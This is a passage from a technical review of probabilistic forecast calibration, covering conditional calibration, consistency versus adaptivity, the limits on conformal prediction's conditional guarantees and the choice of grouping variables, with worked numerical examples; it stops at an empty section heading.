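# Conditional Calibration and Adaptivity Metrics for Probabilistic Forecasts

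## How forecasts can be calibrated on average and wrong for particular cases

A probabilistic forecast is a prediction with a measure of its uncertainty. For example, a weather service gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, or a computational chemistry model predicts a molecule's energy with a standard deviation. Forecasts are calibrated when their stated uncertainties agree with the outcomes. If it rains on about 70% of the days that were given a 70% chance of rain, the forecasts for those days are calibrated.

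A single case can't show whether forecasts are calibrated, because one dry day neither confirms nor refutes a 70% chance of rain. Checking calibration requires a group of cases, and the result depends on which cases are included. The check for average calibration uses all cases together, so forecasts can pass it even if they are overconfident for some kinds of case and underconfident for others. Conditional calibration requires agreement between forecasts and outcomes at every value of a chosen conditioning variable, such as a patient's age, the mass of a molecule or the forecast itself.

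### Four forms of forecast

The simplest probabilistic forecast is a single probability that an event will happen. Average calibration here means at least that the mean stated probability equals the share of cases in which the event occurred. The usual check also groups cases by stated probability, so that the cases given 70% are compared only with 70%. A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency against the stated probability. This check is already conditional, because it conditions on the forecast itself (called auto-calibration when the forecasts are full distributions), but it still pools every kind of case that received 70%.

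A second form is a predicted mean m with a standard deviation u, the reported uncertainty. The z-score of a case is its prediction error divided by the reported uncertainty, z = (y − m)/u, where y is the outcome. If the uncertainties are right, the squared errors average u², so z² should average 1. *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification* (Pernot, 2023) uses this as the test of average calibration. Comparing the mean squared error with the mean of u² is an alternative, but it ignores which uncertainty belongs to which error. In a simulation in Pernot's primer of the same year, *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics*, shuffling the uncertainties among 5,000 cases left the variance of the errors at 0.98 times the mean of u², close to the target of 1, but raised the variance of the z-scores, which should also be 1, to 53.8.

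The third form of forecast is an interval or set. A 90% prediction interval for a number, or a 90% prediction set of possible classes, should contain the outcome in 90% of cases. Coverage is the share of cases in which it does. Marginal coverage is that share over all cases, so for this form it is the same as average calibration. Conditional coverage is the probability that the interval or set contains the outcome at a given input.

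The fullest form of forecast is a whole distribution for the outcome, with cumulative distribution function F. The standard calibration check uses the probability integral transform (PIT), F(y), which is the forecast's cumulative probability at the observed outcome y. An outcome at the forecast median has a PIT of 0.5. If the forecasts are right, a tenth of outcomes fall below the forecast's 10% point, a fifth below its 20% point and so on, so the PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1. For outcomes such as counts, where F has jumps, *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) defines the PIT with a random draw within each jump to restore the evenness. Average calibration means a flat PIT histogram over the whole data set, and for continuous outcomes it ensures that every interval between two forecast quantiles has its stated marginal coverage.

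Conformal prediction, which later sections use, turns the output of any model into sets with guaranteed marginal coverage. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) describes the procedure. The user holds out some cases from training, say 500, and computes for each a score that is high when the model's prediction was poor. For a classifier, this can be one minus the probability that the model gave to the true class. For 90% sets, the threshold is the 451st smallest score (501 times 0.9, rounded up). The set for a new case contains every class whose score is at or below the threshold. Because the new case comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, the score of its true class is equally likely to take any of the 501 ranks, so the set contains the true class with probability at least 90% and, ties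 aside, at most 90% plus 1/501. This guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the sets are then too large to be useful.

### How errors cancel

Suppose a model's 90% intervals cover 98% of the outcomes in one half of the cases and 82% in the other half. Overall coverage is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.90, which matches the stated level. But the intervals in the second half miss 18% of the time, nearly twice the stated rate of 10%, and overall coverage alone does not reveal this.

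A group's size limits how low its coverage can fall. If overall coverage is 90%, the misses make up 10% of all cases. In the worst case they all fall in one group, and a group with share w of the data then has coverage 1 − 0.1/w. That is 80% for half the data, 50% for a fifth, and zero for a tenth. Angelopoulos and Bates use the last case as their example. Intervals that always cover the outcome for 90% of people and never for the remaining 10% have perfect marginal coverage.

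Class probabilities and forecast medians can also be calibrated on average and wrong for particular cases. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a hypothetical classifier that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of people, 60% of whom have cancer. If everyone in one half of the group has cancer and only 20% of the other half do, 0.6 matches the rate for the whole group but is too low for the first half and too high for the second. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) points out that a forecast median can lie above every outcome for men and below every outcome for women, and still have half of all outcomes on each side.

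A PIT histogram checks the whole forecast distribution, but it can look flat even when every forecast is wrong. The meteorologist Thomas Hamill devised an example. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) simulates a version in which the outcome is normal with variance 1 around a mean that changes from case to case. The forecaster picks at random among three faulty forecasts: one centred half a unit too high, one centred half a unit too low, and one centred correctly but with variance 1.69. The two shifted forecasts together produce too many PIT values near 0 and 1, while the over-wide one produces too many in the middle. These errors nearly cancel when pooled, so the cumulative PIT distribution stays within 0.0032 of the uniform one and the histogram of 10,000 cases looks flat.

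The examples so far are constructed, but *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) gives evidence that real models behave this way. The study examined twelve language models on four benchmarks, 48 pairs in all, and derived its groups from the data. It trained a small network to place inputs with similar signed errors (outcome minus stated confidence) near one another, marked out the regions where the model seemed overconfident or underconfident, and then measured calibration in those regions on held-out cases. In 18 of the 48 pairs, the worse region had a smoothed calibration error at least 0.06 above that of the whole test set. That region contained 41% of the test cases on average in those 18 pairs, so where the gap was this large, it was not confined to rare inputs. Some of the other pairs showed much the same overconfidence everywhere, which an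 overall reliability diagram does reveal. The models were base models, without the later training that turns them into assistants, so the pattern may differ in the versions people use.

### From average to individual calibration

The obvious response to cancellation is to check smaller pools. Zhao and colleagues arrange the possibilities by strength, using the PIT:

- Average calibration: the PIT is uniform over all cases.
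- Group calibration: it is uniform within each of several groups that the checker named beforehand, such as men and women.
- Adversarial group calibration: it is uniform within every subset of inputs above a certain size, including whichever one an opponent would pick.
- Individual calibration: it is uniform at every single input value.

Each notion implies the weaker ones above it by averaging. If coverage is 90% in every group, and the groups divide up all the cases, then overall coverage is also 90%, because it is a weighted average of the coverage in each group. The reverse does not hold, since coverage of 98% in one group and 82% in another can also average to 90%.

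Individual calibration is a very demanding standard. If a forecaster always returns the same distribution for the same input, its PIT is uniform at that input only when the forecast matches the true distribution of outcomes given the input. No finite data set can verify this without further assumptions, as the next section explains, so in practice people test calibration on groups and treat individual calibration as the limiting case.

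Höltgen and Williamson (2023) argue in *On the Richness of Calibration* that calibration starts with the individual case. With unlimited data, one would simply compare the prediction at x with the frequency of the event among cases with input x. Groups are needed only because real data sets hold one case per input, or none, so the checker has to include cases with similar inputs. Starting from the individual case seems more useful for someone designing a check, since it makes the grouping an explicit choice with consequences.

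Comparing only the average prediction with the event rate in each group can miss large errors. Höltgen and Williamson give an example in which every prediction is as wrong as possible but the predictor still passes this test. Half the events in every group happen, and the predictor assigns 0 to each event that happens and 1 to each that doesn't, so the average prediction and the event rate are both 0.5. Sorting the predictions within a group by stated probability reveals the problem, because none of the events assigned a probability of 1 happened. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, requires predictions to match event rates, up to a small tolerance, at each predicted probability within every group of a stated collection. The groups may overlap and may number in the thousands.

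### Consistency and adaptivity

Groups need a basis, and two quite different ones are in common use. A checker can sort cases by the uncertainty that the forecast reports, or by features of the input. For forecasts given as a mean and a standard deviation, Pernot calls the resulting properties consistency and adaptivity:

- Consistency: the mean of z² is 1 among cases with reported uncertainty u, for every value of u.
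- Adaptivity: the mean of z² is 1 among cases with input feature x, for every value of x.

The same split applies to intervals, with coverage in place of z² and interval width in place of u.

Checking consistency requires only errors and uncertainties, while checking adaptivity also requires the inputs, which is one reason people do it less often. Höltgen and Williamson trace the habit of sorting by forecast partly to meteorology, where early evaluators had only forecasts and outcomes. Some statisticians also keep to this habit on principle. Philip Dawid proposed in 1984 that forecasts should be judged from the pairs of forecast and outcome alone, and Resin and colleagues confine their review to notions of calibration that meet this requirement. The principle makes sense for ranking forecasters who had different information, but it rules out checking whether a model's uncertainties hold for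 light molecules or for elderly patients. Pernot complained that validation studies in chemistry and materials science had mostly checked only consistency, although end users care mainly about adaptivity.

Can one property hold without the other? Two small examples settle it.

Suppose a forecast reports a standard deviation u of 1 for every case, while the true error variance is 0.25 in group A and 1.75 in group B, and the groups are equally large. With z defined as the error divided by u, the mean of z² is (0.25 + 1.75)/2 = 1, so average calibration holds. Consistency holds too, because every case has the same u and sorting by u leaves them all in one group. Adaptivity fails, because the mean of z² is 0.25 in A and 1.75 in B. The reported standard deviation is twice the true one in A and about a quarter too small in B. If the errors are normal with mean zero, the nominal 90% intervals cover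 99.9% of outcomes in A and 79% in B. Pernot's primer includes a similar simulated data set, in which errors grow with the size of the outcome but the reported uncertainty is constant. The variance of its z-scores is 1.00, even though the uncertainties are wrong nearly everywhere.

The second example turns this around. The true error variance is now 1 for every case, and the reported uncertainty varies at random, unrelated to the errors and to the one feature x that the checker examines. In half the cases 1/u² is 0.5 (u is about 1.41), and in the other half it is 1.5 (u is about 0.82). With a true variance of 1, the mean of z² in any pool is just the mean of 1/u² in that pool. At every value of x the two halves mix equally, which gives (0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 1, so the forecasts are calibrated along x. Sorting by u gives 0.5 where the reported uncertainty is large and 1.5 where it is small. Consistency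 fails. (The cruder comparison of mean squared error with mean u² does catch this one, at 1 against 1.33, though it passes the first example.)

The second example may look suspicious, because it seems that forecasts which are right for every kind of input ought to be right at every level of uncertainty as well. That is true under a condition. Let x stand for the complete input, and suppose that the model computes u from x and from nothing else. Then all cases with the same input have the same u, and the cases at a given value of u are a collection of complete inputs. If the mean of z² is 1 at each of those inputs, it is 1 over the collection:

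E[z² | u] = E[ E[z² | x] | u ] = E[1 | u] = 1.

Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, also take expectations to get from conditional notions of calibration to unconditional ones. Feldman, Bates and Romano (2021), in *Improving Conditional Coverage via Orthogonal Quantile Regression*, rely on the corresponding fact for intervals, that if the endpoints are the true conditional quantiles, an interval's width is independent of whether it misses the outcome. They add a term to the training loss to encourage this independence.

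Calibration at every value of a single feature, such as age, does not guarantee consistency. Cases with the same age do not all have the same u, because u also depends on the rest of the input. The cases at one value of u therefore include only some of the cases at each age, and these can be miscalibrated even when the cases at that age are calibrated as a whole. If the model adds its own randomness to u, for instance by estimating uncertainty from a few random passes through a network, even calibration at every complete input does not guarantee consistency.

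The distinction between consistency and adaptivity disappears when u rises or falls strictly with the feature, since sorting by one then also sorts by the other. Levi and colleagues, according to Pernot, make a related argument that consistency is sufficient because, if each uncertainty value occurs only once in the data, conditioning on it singles out an individual case. Pernot replies that real data sets often repeat the same uncertainty many times, and that one case is not enough to estimate a mean square. The checker therefore has to bin neighbouring uncertainties, so quite different inputs share a bin and their errors can cancel again. This second reply seems decisive for anyone with finite data. In Pernot's own test case, a set of molecular energies, the uncertainties were fairly consistent but clearly not adaptive.

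In work on conformal prediction, "adaptivity" often refers to the size of prediction sets. Angelopoulos and Bates use it for the property that sets are larger for harder inputs and smaller for easier ones, and then formalise it as conditional coverage. However, a method can vary its set sizes in this way without achieving conditional coverage. The simple classifier recipe described earlier gives larger sets when the model is uncertain, but by their account it tends to cover hard subgroups too rarely and easy ones too often. From here on, "adaptivity" alone means calibration conditional on input features, and "set-size adaptivity" means the property of the sets.

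### Calibrated but uninformative

A forecaster can pass every group check without distinguishing between the members of a group. If 30% of the borrowers in each district default, a forecast of 30% for every borrower is calibrated in every district; where default rates differ, giving each borrower their district's rate has the same result. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe this as a way to discriminate while satisfying calibration, since reliable borrowers in a poor district get the same score as everyone else there. For predicted means, the equivalent is to predict the overall average every time. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) calls this "trivially a calibrated prediction", and it can have a far larger error than a prediction that uses the input.

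Gneiting and colleagues give a similar example for full distributions. A number μ represents the state of the atmosphere and is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome is then normal with mean μ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows μ and issues that distribution. The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Both have uniform PITs. The ideal forecaster's 90% interval is μ ± 1.64, while the climatological forecaster's is 0 ± 2.33, about 41% wider. The climatological interval is also not calibrated conditional on μ, since it covers 98% of outcomes when μ is 0 and only 63% when μ is 2. Gneiting and colleagues recommend looking for the sharpest (most concentrated) forecasts among those that are calibrated.

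For event probabilities, the error that calibration misses can be measured with a proper scoring rule, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster states the true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Perez-Lebel and colleagues split the expected penalty into a calibration loss, an irreducible loss from the randomness of the outcomes, and a grouping loss. For the Brier score, the grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among cases that got the same forecast. In the cancer example, the forecast is 0.6 for every case, but the true risk is 1.0 for half of them and 0.2 for the other half. The expected Brier score is 0.24, made up of a calibration loss of zero, an irreducible loss of 0.08 and a grouping loss of 0.16. Two thirds of the penalty therefore comes from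 giving both halves the same forecast.

If a forecast of an event's probability is calibrated at every input, it equals the true probability given that input, which is the best forecast the input allows. Intervals with the right coverage at every input can still be useless. For example, a program that returns the whole number line nine times out of ten, at random, and an empty set otherwise has exactly 90% coverage at every input, but nobody can learn anything from its output. The problem shows up when the intervals are grouped by width, because coverage is 100% for the infinite intervals and zero for the empty ones.

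## What a finite sample can and cannot show

Guaranteeing that a method will achieve conditional calibration on any data set is different from verifying that existing forecasts have it, though people often treat the two as one question. A method without a guarantee may still produce well-calibrated forecasts on a particular problem. If inputs never repeat exactly, neither the guarantee nor the verification is possible without added assumptions. Data can still refute conditional calibration, though, and marginal coverage alone limits how low coverage can be for most inputs.

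### What a method can guarantee

The main theorems concern prediction intervals and sets. Conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage of, say, 90% for every distribution of the data. A stronger guarantee would be that, for every distribution and at almost every input x, the set contains the outcome with probability at least 90%. "Almost every" excludes only inputs whose total probability is zero.

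Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, showed that this guarantee forces prediction sets to be large at inputs that individually have zero probability, as every value of a continuous measurement does. If the outcome is a number, the set has infinite length with probability at least 90% at almost all such inputs. If the outcome is a class, each class belongs to the set with probability at least 90%, so with ten classes the set contains at least nine on average. This holds even when the data are easy to predict and a narrow interval would be enough. Lei and Wasserman (2014), in *Distribution-free prediction bands for non-parametric regression*, give a version in which the lengths are unbounded in every neighbourhood of such an input.

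Vovk's proof works by contradiction. He assumes that a method has the guarantee but, for inputs in some region, returns intervals shorter than a length C more than 10% of the time. He shrinks the region until the training data almost never include a case from it, then changes the outcomes only inside the region, spreading them evenly over a range thousands of times longer than C. The training data look the same as before, so the method still returns short intervals there more than 10% of the time, and these now miss nearly every outcome. The guarantee must hold for every distribution, including the changed one, so the method doesn't have it.

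The theorem's 90% figure can't be raised, because the useless program from the previous section has 90% coverage at every input and returns the whole number line nine times out of ten.

*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) derives the same limit from classical testing theory. A prediction set contains the candidate outcomes that a statistical test does not reject, given the training data and the new input. Rejecting the true outcome is a miss, so 90% coverage means a false-rejection rate of at most 10%. A more powerful test rejects more wrong candidates and so leaves a smaller set.

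Suppose an input x₀ has zero probability, and a candidate outcome for it is drawn uniformly at random from the whole range of outcomes. The guarantee must also hold for a distribution that matches the true one everywhere except at x₀, where real outcomes are spread evenly over the whole range. The training data contain x₀ with probability zero, so they have the same distribution in both cases, and the method rejects a random candidate equally often in both. That can be at most 10% of the time, whereas a useful method would reject most random candidates. The prediction set at x₀ therefore keeps at least 90% of the range on average, which for a score between 0 and 100 is an expected length of at least 90. For an unbounded outcome, applying the argument to longer and longer ranges shows that the expected length is infinite. Tibshirani and colleagues require coverage at every possible input instead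 of almost every one, which keeps the proof short.

Both proofs change the outcomes at inputs that the training data almost surely lack. This step fails when an input value has positive probability. If the only input is a machine setting with twelve positions, a large training set contains many cases at each position. Vovk points out that a conformal predictor can then use only the cases with the same input. Its prediction sets have the right coverage at that input and may be narrow. Ages in whole years also repeat across cases, but combinations of age, blood pressure, weight and twenty laboratory values usually don't.

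*Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012 preprint) notes that a group with positive probability supplies repeated observations even when single inputs do not. A method can therefore guarantee coverage in each group of a fixed partition by calibrating separately within each group. Vovk tried this on a set of emails with a target error rate of 5%. Averaged over eight random splits of the data, a single threshold gave errors on 9.1% of spam and 3.6% of ordinary email, while separate thresholds gave about 5.1% for both. The groups in this experiment were the true labels, but the same method works for groups defined by input features.

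Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, asked whether a method could instead guarantee coverage in every group above a certain size, without a list of those groups. For example, the target might be 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. Raising marginal coverage to 99.5% is one way to achieve this, because even if all the misses fall in one such group, its miss rate is at most 5%. When inputs never repeat, no method with this guarantee can do essentially better in average length.

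Barber and colleagues describe the resulting intervals as generally extremely wide, but how much they widen depends on the tails of the outcome distribution. For normal outcomes with constant variance, raising coverage from 95% to 99.5% widens the interval by 43%, from 1.96 to 2.81 standard deviations on each side. For a t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails, the same change makes the interval more than three times as wide. Protecting smaller groups requires even wider intervals in both cases.

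A less demanding option is to guarantee coverage only for a limited collection of groups. Barber and colleagues measure the richness of a collection by its VC dimension, the largest number of points from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. If the groups are balls in a space of d features, each representing patients similar to a given patient, the VC dimension is d + 1. Their method computes a threshold for each sufficiently large group and gives a new input the largest threshold among the groups that contain it. This guarantees coverage for any collection, but the intervals come close to the best of their kind only if the VC dimension is small compared with the number of cases in the smallest group the guarantee covers. They also show that, for a slightly stronger guarantee, no method improves on raising marginal coverage once a stricter version of the VC dimension reaches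 2n + 2, where n is the number of training cases.

Assumptions about the outcomes can also help achieve conditional coverage. Tibshirani and colleagues note that the textbook interval for linear regression has exact coverage at every input if the outcome is linear in the features, with normal errors of constant variance. Lei and Wasserman assume only that the distribution changes smoothly with the input, and get conditional coverage as the amount of data goes to infinity. Their intervals keep the marginal and group guarantees even if the smoothness assumption is wrong, so they are safer than the linear formula when the model is uncertain.

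### What data can verify

Suppose a checker wants to verify that existing intervals have 90% coverage at every input. For each fresh test case, the checker records the input and whether the interval covered the outcome.

If no input repeats, the record of which test cases were covered cannot distinguish between the following two situations. In the first, coverage is 0.9 at every input. In the second, each input has its own fixed coverage, set independently to 1 with probability 0.9 and to 0 otherwise, so no input has 90% coverage and the intervals for a tenth of inputs always miss. Each test case in the second situation brings a new draw, so it is covered with probability 0.9, independently of the others, as in the first. The record "covered, covered, missed" therefore has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 in both situations, and any other record, whatever its length, is also equally probable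 in both.

Therefore, no statistic can distinguish even coverage from randomly assigned all-or-nothing coverage. If a test accepts the claim 95% of the time when coverage is even, it also accepts it 95% of the time on average over the possible all-or-nothing assignments, so it must accept the claim at least that often for at least one assignment. More test cases do not help. The argument also holds for less extreme values than 0 and 1. Coverage of 0.95 at nine tenths of inputs and 0.45 at the rest also averages 0.9, and drawing each input's coverage independently from those two values in those proportions gives the same distribution of records.

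A checker who could observe pairs of independent outcomes at the same input could quickly distinguish even coverage from all-or-nothing coverage. Under even coverage, 18% of pairs contain one hit and one miss, while under all-or-nothing coverage none do. With 15 pairs, the chance of seeing no such split under even coverage is 0.82¹⁵, or about 5%.

A checker can refute the claim without repeats. If coverage is 90% at every input, it is also 90% in every group chosen without looking at the outcomes. Intervals that cover only 120 of 200 patients at one clinic are therefore strong evidence against the claim. But this method detects a failure only if it is concentrated in a group that someone can describe. In the all-or-nothing situation, any large group chosen beforehand, by clinic, age or formula, has coverage close to 90%, and knowing which inputs were missed in one sample doesn't help to find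 those missed in the next. Passing such a test is therefore evidence of 90% coverage only in the groups examined, and only to the precision that their sizes allow.

Dismissing the all-or-nothing situation as unrealistic means assuming that coverage varies smoothly with the input. The assumption is reasonable, since without it one patient could have perfect coverage and another who weighs a gram more could have none, but it does not come from the test data. If coverage changes slowly with the input, the checker can estimate it at x from nearby cases. Zhao and colleagues warn that such assumptions are hard to verify and become less useful as the number of features grows. They become less useful because fewer cases are close to x. For inputs spread evenly over a unit cube, a smaller cube that holds 1% of them has sides of length 0.1 with two features, 0.63 with ten and 0.95 with a hundred, so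 cases in the last cube can differ by almost the full range of every feature.

Could the checker settle for a confidence interval for the coverage at a given input, instead of a yes or no? Whether an interval covers the outcome is a binary event, so its conditional coverage is the probability of a binary event given the input. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves that confidence intervals for such a probability, if they are valid for every distribution, have a minimum length that does not depend on the sample size when no input repeats. (As *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) notes, similar results hold for conditional means and medians.)

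The two situations above show how severe this is. Suppose the confidence intervals must contain the true coverage at a new input 95% of the time. In the all-or-nothing situation, the true value is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, and nothing in the data indicates which. An interval that contains 1 but not 0 is right only 90% of the time. To reach 95%, at least half of the intervals must contain both 0 and 1, and so span the whole range. The data look the same when coverage is even, so at least half of the intervals must span the whole range in that situation too, however many cases the checker has.

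### Individual calibration with randomized forecasts

Zhao and colleagues prove the same kind of limit for the individual calibration of full distributions. They consider any test that sometimes accepts a deterministic forecaster, which always returns the same distribution for the same input. At each input, they replace the true outcome distribution with a single fixed outcome drawn from it. If inputs never repeat, the data look the same, so the test accepts the forecaster at least as often as before for at least one set of fixed outcomes.

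But the forecaster is now badly wrong, because the PIT at each input is a single number instead of being uniformly distributed. Zhao and colleagues measure the error as the area between the cumulative distributions of the PIT and a uniform variable, which is at least 1/4 when the PIT is a single number. The argument also works if each outcome has a small enough spread instead of being fixed. The limit applies to large unnamed groups too. If the inputs are split by whether their outcome is below the forecast median, one of the two groups contains at least half of the inputs, and the PIT in that group stays within one half of its range.

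They avoid the limit by making the forecast itself random. For each case, the forecaster draws a number r uniformly between 0 and 1 and issues a distribution that depends on both x and r. Individual calibration then requires the PIT at each input to be uniform over the draws of r as well as the outcomes. A sufficient condition is that the PIT equals r for every likely outcome. If r is 0.9, the forecast should place the outcome at its 90% point, so it should be centred too low. If r is 0.1, it should be centred too high.

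One outcome per input is enough to check this condition, because the checker knows r and can compare it with the PIT. The checker computes the share of held-out cases in which the two differ by more than a chosen tolerance. With 1,000 cases, the true share is at most about 0.04 above the observed share, with 95% confidence. If both the share and the tolerance are small, the forecaster is approximately individually calibrated.

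Satisfying this condition makes forecasts much less sharp when outcomes are noisy, because the distribution must be wide enough to give nearly the same cumulative probability to every likely outcome at an input. If the outcomes at some input are normal, for example, a normal forecast with r = 0.5 needs a standard deviation about 16 times theirs to keep the PIT within 0.05 of r for all outcomes within two standard deviations of the mean. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend the approach for outcomes that the input nearly determines, where the uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of how the outcome depends on the input. A forecaster can even satisfy the condition by issuing normal distributions with an enormous standard deviation and a random centre on the same scale, because the outcome then has almost no effect on the PIT.

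They trained neural networks to balance this condition against sharpness. On data about crime rates in US communities, putting more weight on the condition improved calibration in the worst group of a given size but made the forecasts less sharp. Ordinary recalibration after training improved average calibration but did little for the worst groups. In a simulated loan market, the randomized forecasts earned the bank less than standard ones when customers applied at random, and more when customers exploited the bank's errors. Protecting against such exploitation seems the most natural use for randomized forecasts, since an opponent can't exploit an error whose direction changes at random.

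The guarantee is less attractive to a patient or an engineer who receives one forecast, because it holds on average over the forecasts that person might have received. Two people with identical inputs can receive different intervals, and averaging the random forecasts into one stable forecast removes the guarantee. Randomization therefore makes a weaker claim verifiable, but the original claim about deterministic forecasts still cannot be verified.

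### What marginal coverage implies

Marginal coverage still rules out some patterns of failure. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, derives limits that need no smoothness and no list of groups. Let M(x) be the miss rate at input x, that is, one minus the coverage there. With marginal coverage of at least 1 − α, the average of M is at most α. Miss rates can't be negative, so inputs with a miss rate of at least a contribute at least a times their share to that average:

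α ≥ E[M] ≥ a · P(M ≥ a), and therefore P(M ≥ a) ≤ α/a.

Applying Markov's inequality to the miss rate with threshold α/δ gives Colombo's bound, that at least a share 1 − δ of inputs have coverage of at least 1 − α/δ. With 90% marginal coverage and δ = 0.2, at least 80% of inputs have coverage of 50% or more. If more than a fifth of inputs had miss rates above 50%, they alone would push the overall miss rate above 10%.

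A stronger bound is available to someone who knows the variance v of conditional coverage across inputs. Cantelli's inequality limits how often a variable falls far below its mean, given its variance. It implies that at least a share 1 − δ of inputs have coverage of at least

1 − α − √(v(1 − δ)/δ).

With α = 0.1, δ = 0.2 and v = 0.01, the square root is 0.2 and the bound rises from 50% to 70%. The table gives the guaranteed coverage for other shares of inputs when marginal coverage is 90%.

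| Share of inputs, at least | Markov | Cantelli, variance 0.01 | Cantelli, variance unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| 80% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 90% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| 95% | no bound | 46% | no bound |

The last column uses the largest variance that 90% marginal coverage allows, α(1 − α) = 0.09. With this variance, Cantelli's bound is never tighter than Markov's where either is informative, so Cantelli's inequality is worth using only when more is known about the variance. Markov's bound reaches zero at 90% of inputs, which matches the earlier example of intervals that never cover the outcome for a tenth of people.

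Conformal prediction's guarantee and these bounds both average over possible calibration sets, the held-out cases used to set the threshold. A user who calibrates once may draw an unlucky set. Colombo accounts for this by adding a margin γ to α and subtracting exp(−2nγ²) from the share of inputs, where n is the number of calibration cases. With 1,000 cases and γ = 0.05, the coverage guaranteed by Markov's bound falls from 50% to 25%, and this holds with a probability of about 79% over both the input and the calibration set. The bounds also do not show which inputs are badly covered, so the remaining fifth could consist entirely of elderly patients.

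The variance of conditional coverage cannot be estimated without assumptions. It is 0 when coverage is 0.9 everywhere and 0.09 in the all-or-nothing case, where coverage is 1 for 90% of inputs and 0 for the rest, but the two cases produce indistinguishable data when inputs never repeat. Colombo's version for an estimated variance assumes a bound on the error in estimating conditional coverage, and concedes that no finite training set can guarantee such a bound without further assumptions. The 70% figure depends on what the user is willing to assume about how coverage varies between inputs, whereas the 50% figure requires only marginal coverage.

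## Choosing what to condition on and how to form the groups

A test can detect only failures concentrated in a group someone can describe, so the choice of groups largely determines what it can find.

### What each variable tests

Sorting cases by reported uncertainty shows whether small and large uncertainties are equally trustworthy. This matters most to someone who uses the uncertainty to decide which predictions to act on.

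Sorting by an input feature shows whether the uncertainties are calibrated for both light and heavy molecules, for example. Pernot made both checks on 13,885 predicted molecular energies, each with 100 bins, and counted the bins whose 95% confidence interval for the mean of z² contained 1. About 95 should pass if the forecasts are calibrated. When Pernot binned by reported uncertainty, 86 passed, compared with 60 for molecular mass and 62 for the fraction of atoms other than carbon and hydrogen. For many molecules lighter than 120 daltons, the reported uncertainties were about 1.4 times too large. The network did not take mass as an input, and Pernot calculated both features from the chemical formulas, so a checker can often use a simple stand-in when the real inputs are awkward to sort by.

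Grouping forecasts by a known category, such as hospital, sex or product line, shows whether they perform equally well in each group. These categories don't need to be binned, and they are the obvious choice when someone is accountable for the results in each one.

The predicted value is available even when the inputs are not. Sorting by it shows whether the uncertainties are reliable over the whole range of predictions, but the result can be hard to interpret for reasons given below.

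Grouping forecasts by time or place shows whether calibration holds across seasons, hours or regions. *CNN-based Surface Temperature Forecasts with Ensemble Numerical Weather Prediction* (2025) separates land above and below 200 metres, because pooling the two could hide errors in the mountains. Each forecast is an ensemble, a set of simulated outcomes. For each group, the paper plots a histogram of the observed temperature's rank within the ensemble. A flat histogram indicates calibration, as with the PIT.

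Models often do worst on inputs unlike those they were trained on, so distance from the training data is another natural choice. *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* (Xiong, Deng and colleagues, 2023) studied 504 image classifiers. It measured how isolated an image is by its average distance to its ten nearest neighbours, using features from the network's second-to-last layer. The neighbours came from held-out images, which are easier to obtain than the training set. The study then compared images with similar stated confidence from the most crowded and sparsest fifths of the data. Accuracy should be the same in both groups, but it differed significantly for more than 80% of the classifiers, and most were less accurate on the isolated images. Temperature scaling, a common recalibration method that adjusts all confidences with a single parameter, barely changed this.

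Text, images and molecular graphs have no obvious feature to sort by. Pernot suggests using a network's internal representation of each input, or reducing the inputs to a few dimensions with a method such as t-SNE or UMAP, which keep similar inputs close together. Neighbouring points can then form the groups. Taking the representation from the model under test is risky, because inputs that the model fails to distinguish will lie close together. If a skin-cancer classifier does not distinguish skin tones, its representation may mix light and dark skin in every group, and opposite errors on the two can cancel. A representation from a different model may avoid this problem.

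### Variables that are correlated with the error

Pernot advises against conditioning on variables that are strongly correlated with the reported uncertainty or with the error. Conditioning on a variable that closely follows the uncertainty mostly repeats the consistency check. Correlation with the error is a subtler problem, because a real calibration failure also appears as a relation between the variable and the errors.

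Conditioning on the predicted value is the main concern, because the error is the outcome minus the prediction. Suppose the outcomes are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Each prediction m equals the outcome plus independent normal noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reported uncertainty is always 1. The mean of z² over all cases is 1, as it should be. Among cases with the same prediction, the mean is 0.5 + m²/4, which is 0.5 when m is 0 and 1.5 when m is 2.

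The outcomes have the same standard deviation, 0.71, at every value of m. The forecasts fail here because their bias changes with m. When the model predicts 2, for example, the outcomes average only 1. A checker who plots only z² might mistake this bias for uncertainties that are too large for middling predictions and too small for extreme ones. Plotting the mean of z as well would reveal the bias.

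Pernot's primer generates synthetic predictions in a similar way, by adding noise to the true value. Sorting them by predicted value can produce artefacts that are hard to interpret. Pernot attributes these to predictions that do not steadily rise or fall with the input feature. It seems best to sort by an input feature where one is available, and to interpret any check along the predicted value together with the mean error.

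If forecasts are calibrated at every value of the full input, they are also calibrated in every group formed from the inputs, even when the grouping variable is strongly related to the size of the errors. This guarantee does not hold for groups defined by the outcome.

### Why grouping by the outcome fails

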